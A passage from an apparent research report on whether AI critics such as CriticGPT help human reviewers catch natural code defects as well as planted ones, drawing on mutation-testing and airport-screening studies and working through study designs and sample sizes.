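CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code alone. On the detected bugs, contractors working with CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone. Other contractors preferred the assisted critiques to the unaided ones in 60% of comparisons, and preferred CriticGPT's own critiques to the unaided ones slightly more often, in 63%. The main advantage of adding a person was fewer invented bugs. CriticGPT alone invented more bugs and raised more trivial complaints than people did, and the teams fell in between.

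These results can't show whether the gain transfers. The two sets of bugs have different main measures, and critique quality isn't the same as a decision to accept or reject. The natural bugs had also already been caught once, so they were among the easier ones to catch. The critic could help a great deal with those but very little with the bugs that raters had missed.

The study gives mixed evidence on whether rankings of critics on inserted bugs carry over to detected ones. One version of CriticGPT did better than ChatGPT on inserted bugs but could be less comprehensive on detected ones, because it had learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because ChatGPT had received more training. Against a ChatGPT model with similar training, this version of CriticGPT did better on both sets. Adding a search procedure that produced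 longer critiques also improved results on both sets. Still, a developer who tuned a critic only on inserted bugs could make it worse at finding some natural ones without noticing.

### Answers that people had called flawless

McAleese and colleagues also looked for errors that people had missed. They ran CriticGPT on a large set of ChatGPT answers, mostly not about code, that one rater had called flawless. Where CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique at hand. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that CriticGPT had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of the answers that the first contractor had called flawless.

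The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, while the 6% wasn't limited to those, so the difference doesn't establish a fourfold improvement in detection. Suppose CriticGPT flagged a quarter of all the answers, including every answer that an unaided second contractor would have marked down. Unaided contractors would then have marked down 6 / 25, or 24%, of the flagged answers. In that case, CriticGPT would have been good at choosing which answers to review again, but its critiques might have added nothing. The study lacked a comparison group that reviewed the flagged answers without seeing the critiques.

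In an appendix, the researchers report a test with natural errors and independent ground truth. They collected ChatGPT's solutions to hard programming-contest problems and used test suites to see which worked. Contractors saw one working and one failing solution and had 20 minutes to choose the working one without running the code. Critiques from an early GPT-4-sized critic did not help them significantly. The researchers suspect that the test put the critic at a disadvantage, because they sampled many solutions to get a hard pair but gave the critic only one attempt at each solution. A stronger critic might do better now. Of the paper's tests, though, this one comes closest to measuring whether critiques help people judge natural errors, and its result was the least encouraging.

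### Real and artificial hardware bugs

The more recent *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) compares the two kinds of error on the same designs, but with twelve language models as reviewers instead of people. The models reviewed code that describes computer hardware. Each of 42 designs had a correct version, a version with a real bug made by a code-writing model, and a version with a single symbol changed. Across all models, the reviewers missed the real bug in 28 of 504 reviews (5.6%) and the artificial one in 9 of 504 (1.8%). They rejected the correct versions about equally often in both comparisons (22% and 21%).

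Ten of the twelve models missed more real bugs than artificial ones. The reported p-value, below 0.001, is probably too small because the 504 judgments cover only 42 designs. Kenton and colleagues similarly found that AI judges did worse on wrong answers a model had chosen for itself than on assigned ones.

Errors in the ground truth nearly led to a false conclusion about natural bugs. Most models at first seemed to share a weakness, missing 30% to 50% of the bugs made by one code generator. All of these apparent misses came from three designs that failed their tests because of how the simulator handled a delay, not because their logic was wrong. After Mahmud removed these designs, nine of the twelve models missed none of that generator's bugs. A researcher who finds that explanations don't help with natural errors should first check that the supposed errors are real.

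This study shows that catch rates can differ between planted and natural errors. But every reviewer was a model, and none was given an explanation from another model, so the study can't show whether explanations would have helped less with the natural bugs than with the planted ones.

### Do artificial faults predict real ones?

Software engineers have studied a similar question for decades. They judge a set of automated tests by how many mutants it detects, where a mutant is a copy of a program with a small artificial fault, such as a plus changed to a minus. This method makes sense only if tests that detect mutants also detect real faults.

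*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) compared mutants, which are small artificial changes to code, with 357 real faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs. For 73% of the faults, the test that revealed the real fault also detected at least one additional mutant. Another 10% would have needed better ways of making mutants. Simple changes could not imitate the remaining 17%, most of which involved a wrong algorithm. For example, one program checked whether the product of two numbers was zero instead of checking each number separately, but the product can wrongly come out as zero when the numbers are too large or too small for the computer to multiply correctly.

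Sets of tests that detected more mutants also tended to detect more real faults. But Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, pointed out that a larger set of tests detects more of both. Most correlations were between 0.35 and 0.75 when they ignored size, but the correlations fell to between about 0.05 and 0.20 when they compared only sets of the same size. The sets with the highest mutant scores were still better at finding many of the real faults than random sets of the same size, so mutants were useful for improving tests.

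Reviewing time and wariness could have the same effect as test-suite size. Reviewers who take longer or reject more patches will catch more defects, both planted and natural. A strong correlation between the two catch rates would then show that some reviewers are more careful than others, not that an explanation helps equally with both kinds of defect.

Faults planted by people may be harder to find than real ones. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, ran random sets of 100 tests on eight programs. In a program from the European Space Agency with 38 real faults, the tests detected an average of 77% of the real faults and 75% of the mutants. In seven smaller programs with faults planted by hand, the tests detected 90% to 99% of the mutants but only 63% to 93% of the hand-planted faults. The creators of those seven programs had discarded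 about 38% of their original faults for being too easy to detect and 18% for being too hard. Only one program had real faults, so the comparison between hand-planted and real faults is indirect.

*LLMorpheus* (2024) describes later research that confirmed the link between mutants and real faults on larger collections of Java programs. It also describes a study of security vulnerabilities in which only 1.17% of detectable mutants behaved much like a real vulnerability. On the whole, this literature supports using artificial faults to compare methods but gives little reason to trust the exact size of a gain. It also concerns automated tests, which misleading explanations can't affect.

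### Fictional bombs in real luggage

Airports use threat image projection software to plant fake threats during ordinary screening. The software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag, and the screener learns afterwards that the threat was fake. This gives screeners regular practice and lets supervisors measure how often screeners catch the fake threats, even though real bombs almost never appear.

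Testing whether that catch rate predicts performance on real threats is much harder. Real bombs are too rare to calculate a catch rate, and nobody has a complete count of the weapons that screeners miss. Covert tests, in which inspectors carry mock weapons through a checkpoint, are closer to reality because the object is physically present. But their results also depend on body scanners, searches and staff other than the person at the X-ray screen. A screener who encountered one covert test a year would need decades to get a useful individual score.

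A high score on projected threats is good evidence that a screener is paying attention and recognizes the kinds of object in the image library. It is weaker evidence that the screener would catch an unfamiliar bomb or a carefully hidden one. Development teams are in a better position than airports, because a model that makes a serious mistake in 1 patch out of 100 eventually produces enough natural defects for a comparison.

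### A test of transfer

To test transfer directly, a researcher shows the same reviewers both kinds of error in the same sessions:

1. Collect natural errors from several sources, including failures that surfaced after review, and plant errors of similar types in other outputs.
2. Ask a separate group of reviewers to judge all the errors without explanations, and pair natural and planted errors that have similar catch rates.
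3. Generate every explanation by the process that the team would use in practice.
4. Mix both kinds of error with sound outputs in a counterbalanced design.
5. Subtract the gain on planted errors from the gain on natural ones, and compare the result with a margin fixed in advance.

Mixing the two kinds of error in one study keeps prevalence and the reviewers' general wariness the same for both. Both also share one false-alarm rate, measured on the same correct outputs, so only the catch rates can differ.

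Matching on difficulty matters because the same increase in odds produces different percentage-point gains at different starting rates. In the example, explanations raise the odds of catching a defect by a factor of 1.9, which takes the catch rate from 30% to 45%. The same factor would raise a rate of 70% to 82%, a gain of 12 points, and a rate of 10% to about 17.5%, a gain of 7.5 points. Without matching, a researcher might blame poor transfer for a difference in gains that comes only from the starting rates.

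A label such as "subtle" isn't enough to match errors by difficulty. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors at three levels of severity in scientific papers, but notes that errors of different types at the same level, such as a mathematical error and a wrong citation, may not be equally hard to catch. Catch rates from a pilot are a better basis for matching but still rough, so the researcher should compare the catch rates without explanations again in the main study.

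Matching can also remove the most important errors, because some natural defects may be so well hidden that nobody can plant an equivalent. The researcher should therefore report the gain for all natural errors too, weighted for how they were selected. The matched comparison tests whether explanations work differently on planted and natural errors of equal difficulty, but a team deciding whether to use explanations needs the weighted result.

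The margin in step 5 should depend on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a missed defect is as bad as 20 false alarms, the explanations in the example need a gain of about 10 points to be worthwhile. With a gain of 15 points on planted defects, the team could accept a gain on natural errors that is up to 5 points smaller. The researcher concludes that the size of the gain carries over well enough only if the whole confidence interval for the difference (natural minus planted) lies above −5 points. Finding "no significant difference" isn't enough, since a study with very few errors will nearly always produce that result.

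The ranking of explanations needs a separate test, with at least two kinds of explanation. The researcher checks whether the kind that helps more with planted errors also helps more with natural ones, and by how much. If both kinds give nearly the same gain, a change in their order may be due to chance and has little practical importance.

### Why the comparison needs so many judgments

Detecting a difference between two gains takes about four times as many judgments as detecting a single gain of the same size. Suppose each group makes n judgments of defects, and the variance of a single judgment is v, roughly the same in every group. A gain is the difference between two catch rates, so its variance is 2v/n. The difference between the planted and natural gains involves four catch rates, so its variance is 4v/n. Each group therefore has to be twice as large, and there are twice as many groups.

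| What the study has to detect | Judgments per group | Groups | Total judgments of defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gain of 15 points | 160 | 2 | 320 |
| A difference of 15 points between two gains | 320 | 4 | 1,280 |
| A difference of 7.5 points between two gains | 1,280 | 4 | 5,120 |

So the total is four times as large if explanations work on planted defects and do nothing for natural ones. If they work half as well on natural defects, the difference between the two gains is half the original gain, which quadruples the sample again and makes the total 16 times as large. Using the exact catch rates instead of one value of v makes the totals slightly smaller. At 50 minutes per patch, 5,120 judgments of defective patches and as many of sound ones would take more than 8,500 hours.

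These figures are based on the assumption that all judgments are independent. In practice, the number of distinct errors can limit precision more than the number of judgments does, because planted and natural errors are different items and the variation between items doesn't cancel when the two gains are compared. Suppose the gain varies between defects with a standard deviation of 15 points. With 40 planted and 40 natural defects, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends at least 6.5 points either way, however many reviewers take part. Such a study can't reliably establish that the loss is under 5 points. To have an 80% chance of doing so when the two gains are equal, it would need about 140 defects of each kind, even with unlimited reviewers. At a prevalence of 1%, finding 140 natural defects means checking about 14,000 unselected patches.

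A researcher with 140 natural defects and enough reviewers could measure the gain on those defects directly, to within about 2.5 points, and would no longer need the planted defects to decide whether to use the explanations. A precise test of transfer is worth running mainly when a team wants to reuse its planted set many times, for example to test every new version of a critic.

Most teams would do better to compare several formats on planted errors and then test only the best one on natural errors. The counterbalanced design with 40 reviewers and 40 defects had about 85% power to detect a gain of 15 points, which is enough to check the direction of the effect. Chance has probably inflated the best format's measured gain a little, so the natural test should allow for a smaller one.

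### Predicting the natural gain from what the critic finds

A critic that exposes more planted defects than natural ones inflates the measured gain, and a researcher can estimate by how much with few or no additional reviewers. The researcher gives the critic a set of known natural errors and counts how often it names the real fault. Suppose that in a study of planted defects, the critic names 60% of them. Its critiques raise the catch rate by 40 points for those defects and lower it by 5 points for the others, because reviewers trust a critique that found nothing. The average gain is

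0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 5 = 22 points.

If the same critic names only 25% of natural defects, the predicted gain is

0.25 × 40 − 0.75 × 5 = about 6 points.

The critiques would lower the catch rate overall if the critic named fewer than about 11% of natural defects. This prediction assumes that people respond the same way to correct critiques of planted and natural defects, which may be wrong if natural defects are harder to understand even once pointed out.

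### Randomized trials in ordinary work

The most direct test is to randomly assign the explanations in real reviews. Such a trial has natural errors at their natural frequency, with the usual deadlines and feedback, so the only remaining question about transfer is whether the result holds for other teams and later models. McAleese and colleagues noted in 2024 that there were few long-term studies of oversight methods in production.

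If researchers randomly choose which patches come with an explanation, both groups will contain about the same number of defects. They can then compare how many real defects reviewers catch in each group without having to find every defect that reviewers miss. In the example, reviewers catch 3 defects per 1,000 patches without explanations and 4.5 with them. Detecting this difference with 80% power takes about 26,000 patches per group. Experts would have to examine only the roughly 3,300 rejected patches, to check which rejections were right. A company with 100 reviewers who each handle 20 patches a day could collect the data in a little over five weeks.

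As in a sandwiching study, the experts should not see the explanations or know which group a patch was in. Otherwise they may confirm more catches in the group with explanations just because they found a failing input in a critique.

Assigning explanations patch by patch cancels differences in skill between reviewers, but what a reviewer learns from an explanation on one patch can carry over to patches without one. Assigning them by reviewer reduces this problem, and assigning them by team reduces it further because colleagues talk to each other. Each step requires more reviewers, since people in the same team resemble one another. The trial should also run long enough to show whether people stop reading the explanations. A five-week average can hide a benefit that was large in the first week and gone by the last.

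To learn which defects still get through, the researcher needs to audit a random sample of accepted patches, because counting catches doesn't reveal them. Audits are a poor way to compare the two groups because missed defects are rare in both. There are about 7.4 per 1,000 accepted patches without explanations and 5.9 with them, and detecting that difference would take audits of about 49,000 accepted patches in each group. An audit of 1,000 per group would find only six or seven defects in each, but even those could show, for instance, that most of the undetected defects are missing permission checks, which the planted set never included.

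Later bug reports and outages cost less to collect but are even less complete. If 30% of missed defects cause a visible failure within six months, the trial would need about 145,000 patches per group to detect a difference in failures. The researcher should still record these reports and outages, using the same follow-up period for both groups, because they include damage from defects that an auditor might not have recognized.

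A team can also add a few planted defects to the trial, as airports do with fictional threats. It can then compare the gain on planted defects with the gain on natural ones for the same reviewers and working conditions. If the two gains stay close over several trials, the team has a reason to rely on planted defects for quick tests between trials. It would have to repeat the comparison after a major change to the model, because a new model may make different mistakes.
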